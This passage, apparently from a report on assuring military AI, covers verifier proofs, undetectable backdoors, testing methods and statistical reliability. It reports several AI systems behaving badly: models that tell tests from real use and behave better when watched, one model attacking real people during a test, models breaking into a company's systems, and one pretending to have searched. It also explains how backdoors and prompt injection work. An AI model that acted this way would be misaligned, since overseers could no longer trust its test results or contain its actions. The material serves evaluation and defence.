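The organisers also had to decide what counts as a counterexample when the arithmetic is inexact. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the stated limits. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the input can be at most 1, and the property is that the output stays below 1.00005. One verifier can prove this property, but if the rules allow an input of 1.0001, another can "refute" it, and both answers count as correct.

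Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output clearly breaks the property, the counterexample overrides any claimed proof. If the output breaks the property only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the verifier still gets points, but the counterexample doesn't override other verifiers' claims. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed environment makes borderline verdicts repeatable but doesn't guarantee they are true on every machine.

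A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) from the previous section, where x lies between −1 and 1 and the property is y ≤ 1.5. The linear bounds on the two neurons, together with the opposite of the property, are

h₁ − x/2 ≤ 0.5

h₂ + x/2 ≤ 0.5

−h₁ − h₂ < −1.5

Adding the three lines gives 0 < −0.5, which is impossible, so no counterexample exists. In general, the verifier supplies a multiplier for each line, and the checker multiplies, adds and looks for a contradiction. The checker must also confirm that the inequalities follow from the network. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that a checker can do the sums in exact fractions, in time proportional to the size of the problem. However, a proof that splits into a million cases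 needs a contradiction for each case.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that verifying a mature verifier would be close to infeasible, so people should instead verify the checker, the program that checks the verifier's proofs. This works only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees itself. The verifier Marabou already produces proofs, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so researchers wrote a separate one in Imandra, a language suited to exact calculation and formal proof. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from all entrants.

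Even a checked proof can apply only to an ideal network that calculates exactly, whereas the deployed network rounds its calculations. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses both proof checking and rounding by defining a network once in the proof language Lean and using that definition for exact proofs, for calculations with rounding and for checking certificates.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

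An inspector may also want to know whether the people who trained a network hid a backdoor in it, a mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change the network's answer by altering the input slightly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable by any feasible inspection, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

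If the inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers, the result applies to any classifier. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the key's owner can produce. Without the key, an inspector can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.

For some simple networks, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The malicious trainer uses the agreed data and training algorithm, and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The proofs that the backdoor is undetectable rely on assumptions that nobody has proved. For one type of network, the assumption is that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on similar problems being hard.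 For networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the assumption is that nobody can quickly find a group of points that are all linked to one another, hidden among a large number of randomly linked points.

These results also limit what verifiers can do. Suppose a training method produces robust networks, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in them so that every input has a nearby altered version that gets a different label. A fast, sound verifier that certified the honest networks would reject the backdoored ones, and so detect the backdoor. Because the backdoor is undetectable, a sound verifier must either fail to certify the honest networks too or take infeasibly long. A completed proof for one photograph still rules out any backdoor that works by changing that photograph within the tolerance, as long as the proof holds for the deployed program.

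Later work has both weakened and extended the 2022 result. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the earlier backdoors that stay hidden when someone inspects the weights cover only networks with one hidden layer. In the lattice-based construction, an attacker without the key can do at least as well as the key's owner, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

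Their own construction works for deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with fixed random weights and whose later layers meet certain smoothness conditions. If the compression is strong, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could tell only slightly better than chance whether someone had tampered with the network. Whoever holds the key can take any input and find a quite different one that produces almost the same output, and an attacker could use this to make a detector miss something.

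Attackers who can only corrupt the training data have less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can learn the backdoor's secret rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. However, the defender must first obtain examples that trigger the backdoor, and the argument doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the training randomness or writes the weights directly.

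Sometimes a user can remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds numbers but is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, runs the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then runs it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always correct. This works because addition has a known structure that lets the user replace one calculation with several random ones. The paper extends the method to tasks whose true answers nearly follow certain kinds of formula, such as linear functions and polynomials, but nobody has such a formula for recognising a missile.

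A buyer could instead supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program correctly. Producing that proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The proof also helps only if the supplier's sole role is to provide computing power, because a buyer who relies on the supplier to design the training has no agreed program to check against.

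## Choosing tests and searching for failures

No verifier can yet prove useful properties of a large language model, so evidence for many of the systems that armed forces want to field has to come from tests. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so each test has to represent many untried ones. Richard and colleagues describe the aim as finding the smallest set of test cases that uncovers the most behaviour. The usual methods come from conventional software testing.

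### Letting one test stand for many

Suppose a drone's control program must prevent take-off when the wind exceeds 15 metres per second. In equivalence partitioning, the tester sorts inputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, and tries one input from each. Here the classes are winds up to 15 and winds above 15. Boundary value analysis adds tests at the edge, such as 15.0 and 15.1, because programmers sometimes write "less than" where they meant "at most". If the program compares the wind with a single fixed limit, these four tests can represent every wind speed.

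Combinatorial designs test several conditions at once. If a camera can work by day or night, in clear air or fog, and from high or low altitude, there are eight combinations, but four tests can cover every pair of conditions.

| Test | Light | Air | Altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | High |
| 2 | Day | Fog | Low |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Low |
| 4 | Night | Fog | High |

The reduction in tests grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair of values. The method assumes that a fault depends on no more than two conditions, so a camera that failed only when night, fog and low altitude coincided would pass all four tests in the table.

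These methods also assume that inputs in the same class lead to the same kind of behaviour. The tester can confirm this for the drone by reading its code, but a learned model has no such code to read, and its answer may change within a class. "Fog" is one value in the tester's table, but the model receives different numbers from every bank of fog. The traffic-sign recognisers in the 2026 verification competition changed their answers after alterations of 15 shades or less, although a person would usually put the original and the altered sign in the same class. Boundary value analysis is also hard to apply, because nobody knows where the model's boundaries are.

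The same weakness affects command and control. In the earlier example, an agent proposed moving both a maintenance unit and the unit screening the main attack. A tester who grouped both moves under "unit reassignment" and tried only the maintenance unit would not learn that the agent would leave the main attack exposed.

The tester could split the class by the unit's role and the time left before the attack. That would separate these two cases, but moving a maintenance unit can also be dangerous if the screening force's vehicles depend on it. Richard and colleagues point out that testers can list the units and data feeds but not the reassignments an agent could build from them. If each of 40 units could take any of ten tasks, there are 10^40 possible allocations. Sorting proposals by their consequences, such as whether any unit loses its protection, would produce better classes, but someone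 has to work out those consequences first.

Test results are also harder to interpret when an agent chooses its own sources. Suppose testers switch off one ship's radar to see how well an agent maintains a picture of nearby vessels, and the agent responds by querying different aircraft and submarines. If the picture gets worse, the cause could be the missing radar or the agent's choice of replacements, and the testers need repeated runs to separate the two. Richard and colleagues report that recent work on agents therefore checks that test cases have exercised the declared steps of the workflow, the rules for using tools and the restrictions on the agent, rather than every possible action.

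### Coverage inside the network

Testers of conventional software often report coverage, the share of the program's lines that at least one test has run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because a single input usually runs all the code. Researchers have instead proposed measures of neuron activity.

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output rises above a threshold in at least one test. Path coverage counts the combinations of active and inactive neurons that the tests produce. Surprise coverage is based on how much the neurons' values on a test input differ from their values on the training data. The tester divides the range of possible differences into bands and counts the bands the tests reach.

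A network from the discussion of proofs shows how all three can miss a failure. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose the output must never exceed 0.4. The network breaks this rule whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6. A single test at x = 1 activates both neurons and gives an output of 0, so the network passes with 100% neuron coverage. Tests at −1, 0.2 and 1 produce every possible combination of active and inactive neurons, and the network passes those too.

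Suppose that those three values were also the training data, and that surprise is the distance from a test's neuron values to the nearest ones in training. The faulty input x = 0.5 has a surprise of 0.3, and so does x = 0.79, whose output of 0.21 is acceptable. Testing x = 0.79 would therefore cover the same surprise band as the faulty input without revealing the fault.

Full path coverage is impossible for larger networks because the number of combinations can double with each neuron. Experiments can show whether higher coverage finds more failures, but a fair comparison needs test sets of the same size, since adding tests tends to increase both coverage and the number of failures found. Richard and colleagues, citing four studies published between 2019 and 2024, call these measures "imperfect and hard to interpret". That makes a coverage figure too weak to treat as evidence of safety, but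 low coverage is still a useful warning. If a tenth of the neurons never became active in any test, an inspector would have good reason to ask which inputs activate them.

### Searching for failures

Testers can also go looking for inputs that make the system fail. If they have the network's weights, they can use the same calculus that developers use in training. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss L. A gradient attack leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to increase the loss:

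xᵢ ← xᵢ + η·sign(∂L/∂xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, η is the step size, and the sign shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel increases the error. The tester repeats the step while keeping every pixel within a set tolerance.

This is far more efficient than trying changes at random. In a simplified example, the score for the right label moves by 0.01 for each shade of change in a pixel, up for some pixels and down for others. If a tester alters 10,000 pixels by two shades each at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 2. If the tester instead chooses the harmful direction for each pixel, the score falls by 200. Real networks are less regular, but this is roughly why a network can withstand random noise and still fail under a deliberate change that is no larger.

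Pixel changes may have no physical counterpart, so other searches vary the scenario in a simulator. For example, the tester describes an encounter between two aircraft by their speeds and headings, and scores each simulated run by how close they came to each other. An optimisation program keeps the closest encounters, changes the speeds and headings slightly, and tries again. This works when such changes bring the aircraft gradually closer to a collision. If a collision happens only in one narrow set of conditions, and similar conditions keep the aircraft safely apart, the scores don't indicate which changes lead towards it.

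Red teams are people, sometimes helped by other models, who play the attacker. They can look for weaknesses that are hard to express as a score. To test an agent that reads reports, a red team might hide an instruction in one and see whether the agent carries it out. Richard and colleagues explain that a language model can wrongly treat retrieved text as a command, and that checking the format of the text does not show that the text is safe.

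Pan and colleagues compare such searches with accelerated testing, in which engineers put equipment under extra stress to make it fail sooner. Engineers can often convert hours at high temperature into years of ordinary use because they know how heat affects wear. Testers have no established formula for converting failures under attack into a failure rate in the field.

OpenAI's experience suggests that it is hard to convert results on prompts known to cause failures into predictions about a model's behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether a new model's results on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave showed which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after its release. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the results gave the right direction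 in seven of them, about what chance would give.

### When a search finds nothing

A failure that a search finds is solid evidence because anyone can run the system on the same input, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. In the 2026 verification competition, the winner found counterexamples for at least 175 problems on which the simpler program SuperSimple found none. Donaldson adds that the number of bugs testers find depends on the quality of the search, how reliable the software already is, and how much earlier testing has hardened it. If developers fix every failure that one search method finds, that method may then find nothing even though other kinds of failure remain.

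What an empty search is worth depends on the chance that it would have found a fault. Suppose an inspector thinks a system is as likely as not to have a serious flaw. If the search would find such a flaw 95% of the time, an empty result lowers the inspector's estimate from 50% to about 5%. If it would find the flaw only 30% of the time, the estimate falls to just 41%:

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

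Testers can estimate the chance that a search will find a fault by planting known faults and counting how many it finds, although real faults may be harder to find. A supplier can reduce that chance to almost zero by hiding a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described. Testers also have limited time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of computing are putting pressure on the people who evaluate frontier models.

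### Simulation and the field

Armed forces can't crash thousands of aircraft or rehearse a real war, so many of these tests have to run in simulation. A simulator can produce only the conditions its makers thought to include. If an infrared simulator has no hot radiators, testers won't discover that the sensor mistakes radiators for people. Systems also fail some simulated tests because of simulator flaws that they would never meet in use.

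Williams and colleagues measured this mismatch for language models. Before a new model's release, they took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new one rewrite the last reply. A separate model graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release the researchers graded real use in the same way. The rates of misbehaviour they had forecast were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

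The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. It involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they ran GPT-5.4's own conversations through the simulation and compared the results with its real use. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. That environment caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the simulation ran the model through slightly different software, a difference they have since corrected.

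Realistic test environments are harder to simulate for agents because the tools must respond to what the agent does. Rebuilding every database and network is often impractical, but connecting an untested agent to the real ones can cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July 2026.

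Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the tools' responses instead. At first, another model that compared simulated sessions with real ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model could consult the original session, the code at that date, past tool responses and read-only copies of network services. These were coding sessions, which had plentiful records. A defence ministry could replay its staff exercises in the same way, but it would have no record of how an enemy would have reacted to orders that nobody gave.

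### Models that recognise tests

The mismatch matters more if the system can tell a test from real use. Language models can reason about their situation, and often do. A simple image recogniser can't, although it may handle simulated pictures differently from real ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. In one such test, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure comes from *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure alone doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated or that it behaved differently as a result.

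Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can recognise tests when asked. Each model read records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and answered questions about whether each was a test. A model's score was the share of pairs of one test and one real use in which it rated the test as more test-like, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within months.

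Many tests are easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own sessions, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of the ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning referred to obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

Recognition undermines the inference from test to use only if behaviour depends on it. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of the runs that it takes for tests and in 10% of the runs that it takes for real. If it takes 95% of tests and 5% of real operations for tests, the two failure rates are

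in testing: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

in use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%

More trials would give the testers a more precise figure for the first rate and tell them nothing about the second.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence on how test awareness affects behaviour is mixed, and the effect differs between models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempted two Anthropic models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut the shortcuts from 34% of runs to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls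 it very tentative.

Other studies found that awareness of being tested had little effect by itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring substantially improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. A model that wrongly guesses that testers want persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in ordinary work.

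For military use, a model that mistakes reality for a test is more alarming than one that mistakes a test for reality. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in replays the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. An agent that has spent months in exercises could similarly mistake a real order for a simulated one.

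A low failure rate in a test doesn't set a reliable upper limit on the failure rate in use, and a high one may overstate it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's output so often referred to being in a test.

### How testers can respond

One response is to measure the effect by running the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did. Developers don't always report such comparisons. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

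Testers with access to a model's internals can go further. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal values so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes this work. A foreign inspector would rarely have access to a model's internals.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it suspected a simulation. Testers then can't use that suspicion as an excuse to ignore failures, but the recommendation doesn't help with a model that behaves well because it suspects a test.

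More realistic scenarios make tests harder for models to recognise, and *EvalDetectBench* can show testers which of their tests are easiest to spot. The best material for these scenarios comes from real use. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated sessions as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The forecasts also gave the right direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for forecasts based on difficult prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change, although they were more accurate for most of the kinds whose rates changed substantially.

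Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Replacing OpenAI's private records with a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Neither version is likely to reveal rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The method also needs records of conditions like those the system will face, and an armed force preparing for its first crisis with a new agent would not have them.

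## Statistical assurance from trials and samples

To estimate a system's failure rate, testers have to draw trials at random from the conditions in which people will use it, and count the failures. A search for failures can't give this rate, because testers choose inputs that are likely to make the system fail.

The simplest bound comes from a run without failures. Suppose a missile recogniser fails on each image with probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the odds of the next. It then gets through n images without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the testers find the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

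(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 images without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the recogniser fails on fewer than 1 image in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the recogniser would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all 3,000 without a failure. With one failure, the testers need about 4,740 images in total to reach the same bound.

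Good systems often fail this test. A recogniser that fails on only 1 image in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 images. A supplier can also get a poor system through by repeating the test. A recogniser that fails on 1 image in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing each time, so a supplier who runs the test 14 times without disclosing it has a better than even chance of passing at least once. An inspector therefore needs the record of every attempt.

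Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial, because the choice affects what they can claim. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's exposure in hours of work or tool calls, and warn that organisations rarely record this exposure. If an agent completes 60 tasks of 50 tool calls each, it has made 3,000 calls without a failure, but testers who count whole tasks can claim only that fewer than 1 in 20 will fail.

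### Very low failure rates

By the same formula, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through a similar case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their program was required to have a failure probability of at most 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission. At that limit, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

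Butler and Finelli also examined whether a debugging record could replace such long runs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after programmers removed one bug to 0.0008 after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

Testing is more practical for a system that rarely has to act. If a program received one input a month in use and testers could run ten a second, the average wait for a failure in testing would drop to 16 days. Software that advises on rare emergencies can't be tested that quickly, however, because someone has to judge each answer, and officers can't assess ten crisis plans a second.

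Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no earlier opinion of a program should expect after t₀ hours without a failure, and derived

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will be failure-free, and the same confidence about a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. Littlewood and Strigini didn't regard the aviation target of one failure per billion hours as excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

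In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to show an acceptable injury rate.

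Faster computers have since made very long simulated runs practical. Looking back after nearly 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that the doubt is then about whether the simulator is accurate and whether the oracle marks the answers correctly. They also objected to readers who had taken their argument to set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The lowest failure rate that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can pay for.

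In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology needed to protect against an enemy makes it harder to keep the design simple enough to prevent faults. An armed force could easily run 3,000 trials of a target recogniser, but whether an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on what happens after an error.

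### Counting earlier evidence

These calculations leave out everything engineers knew before the trials. Bayesian methods let engineers include that knowledge by starting with a probability that the system is good and updating it as results come in. But engineers usually can't justify a full set of starting probabilities. An engineer might be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000" but not know how to spread the other 10% among higher failure rates.

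Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the statement that the engineer can defend and assumes the worst about the rest. If the system is good, the method takes its failure rate ε to be exactly 1 in 100,000. If it isn't, the method takes the rate p to be only just above the 1 in 1,000 that the testers want to rule out, because such a system is the hardest to tell from a good one. Each clean trial then raises the odds that the system is good by a fixed factor:

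odds after n trials = odds before × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n

An engineer who starts out 90% sure has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95%, or 19 to 1, means roughly doubling those odds, which takes about 750 clean trials instead of 3,000. An engineer who starts out only 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9, must multiply them by 171, and needs about 5,200 clean trials.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to the self-driving example. With 90% prior confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, the required distance fell from 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10% prior confidence, it rose to 476 million.

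An engineer who starts out 95% sure needs no trials, so the grounds for the starting figure should be examined as carefully as the test results. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on simulation or, better, on conventional verification of a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car whatever the learned model does. A developer's record is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier products of a development method succeeded, the next one has an expected (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. Eight successes in a row therefore give 90%, and only if the new product closely resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure that resemblance for software.

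### Trials that resemble one another

The formula p ≈ 3/n also assumes independent trials, and field tests rarely provide them. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 30 flights that took 100 images each. Images from one flight share the same weather, light and terrain, so the recogniser tends to succeed or fail on them together. If the correlation between two results from the same flight is ρ, and each flight supplies m images, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

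n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 images are equivalent to 3,000/10.9, or about 275, independent images. The bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 92. Spreading the same number of images over 300 flights would make them equivalent to about 1,580 independent images.

This is a rule of thumb, because the formula describes how much an average varies, and the exact effect on a clean run depends on how the failures cluster. Testers also can't measure the correlation between failures in a run without failures, so they have to estimate it from earlier versions of the system or from less serious errors.

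Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a model in which failures can come in streaks. If x is the average failure rate and λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure, then

P(n clean trials) = (1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1)

A system that fails on 1 trial in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent trials. If its failures come in streaks of two on average (λ = 0.5), the chance rises to 22%. With streaks of ten on average (λ = 0.9), it rises to 74%, because the same failure rate produces fewer streaks and the test is more likely to miss them all.

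Salako and Zhao let an assessor include doubts about independence in the calculation, but these doubts can limit what testing achieves. For example, an assessor might see a 10% chance that the system fails on 1 case in 100 and that all its results in a test campaign will go the same way. Such a system would pass a campaign of any length with probability 0.99. A clean run is therefore almost no evidence against this possibility, and the assessor's confidence can't rise much above 90% however long the testing lasts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) presents a related method that also takes account of the assessor's confidence that the software has no faults. That could help with a short conventional program, but nobody could believe that a recogniser already known to mislabel some images is free of faults.

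Correlated failures also weaken the case for having several systems vote. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can justify assuming independence for software. They described an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Agents built on the same language model have much more in common than those versions did, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents often failed together.

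### Conditions that an enemy can create

Even independent trials describe only the mixture of conditions from which testers drew them. Suppose the recogniser always fails when a certain pattern of netting covers a launcher, and the pattern occurs once in 10,000 cases. The chance that 3,000 trials never include it is

(1 − 0.0001)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

The testers would then probably certify a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the recogniser had no other faults, they would be right, because its true rate is 1 in 10,000. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can make the recogniser fail every time by putting the pattern on every launcher. Running 30,000 trials would give a 95% chance of encountering the pattern at least once, but the enemy can also look for rarer patterns. Adversarial searches are better suited to this problem than random trials.

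For less extreme changes, testers can work out how far a bound will stretch. If no kind of case becomes more than r times as common in use as it was in the trials, then

failure rate in use ≤ r × failure rate in trials

A change of season might make some kinds of image three times as common, which would raise a bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The netting becomes 10,000 times as common, so the formula gives a bound above 100%, which is uninformative. The formula also does not cover conditions that were absent from the trials. If 2% of wartime images are of a new kind, the recogniser might fail on all of them, so the overall failure rate could exceed 2%.

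Another approach is to estimate a separate failure rate for each situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) does for learned components in automated driving. The overall rate is the average of these rates, weighted by how often each situation occurs. For example, a recogniser might fail on 1 image in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 by night. If 95% of its images are taken in daylight, it fails on about 1 in 1,700. If the fighting moves to the night and only 20% are taken in daylight, the same recogniser fails on about 1 in 125. A commander who had only the first overall figure would not expect the increase.

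If testers bound the failure rate in every listed condition, the highest bound applies to any mixture of those conditions, including one that an enemy chooses. But to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 in every one of ten conditions, testers need about 5,300 trials without a failure in each, or 53,000 altogether. The method also assumes that each condition is uniform, so an enemy could still look for a weakness within "night" or "fog".

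The operator can also change the conditions of use in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, which combines staged deployment with conservative Bayesian inference. The operator starts with a small deployment, uses its clean record to support a claim about a limited period ahead, and expands as the record grows. Related work applies evidence from an old version of the software to a new one, assuming the new version is an improvement. For a retrained model, that assumption needs its own evidence, because retraining can improve average performance while making some cases worse. Staged deployment is harder to apply to war, since years of clean peacetime patrols may include few of the conditions of the first day of fighting.

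### Certificates for language models

The same statistics apply to language models if testers can define a distribution of prompts, meaning a set of possible prompts and the probability of drawing each one. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this purpose. The tester lists the elements of a scenario and how they can combine. The program then draws combinations at random, turns each into a prompt, runs the model and checks the answer. From k acceptable answers in n trials, it calculates a range that should contain the true success rate. The usual calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, extends the reasoning for runs without failures to runs with any number of them.

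In one demonstration, the elements were a car, a road barrier and the weather. A driving simulator turned each combination into a picture, and a model that reads images answered a question about it. The program controlled whether there was a barrier in the road, so it could mark the answers without a human. The table gives 95% ranges for the share of correct answers, based on 200 samples per test.

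| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

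Both are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. But they show how much a bound can depend on one detail of the distribution. A tester who sampled clear and rainy scenes equally often would have found that Qwen2-VL answered about 45% of the right-turn questions correctly, a rate that matches neither condition. Both models judged the need to stop more accurately in rain, so rain did not always make the questions harder.

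The low right-turn score also depends on the specification, under which the right answer was always yes because the simulated road was clear. In one case that Chaudhary and colleagues count as a failure, Qwen2-VL advised against turning because of poor visibility, advice that some careful drivers would have accepted. The range of 3–10% precisely measures how often the model met the specification, but the specification itself is debatable.

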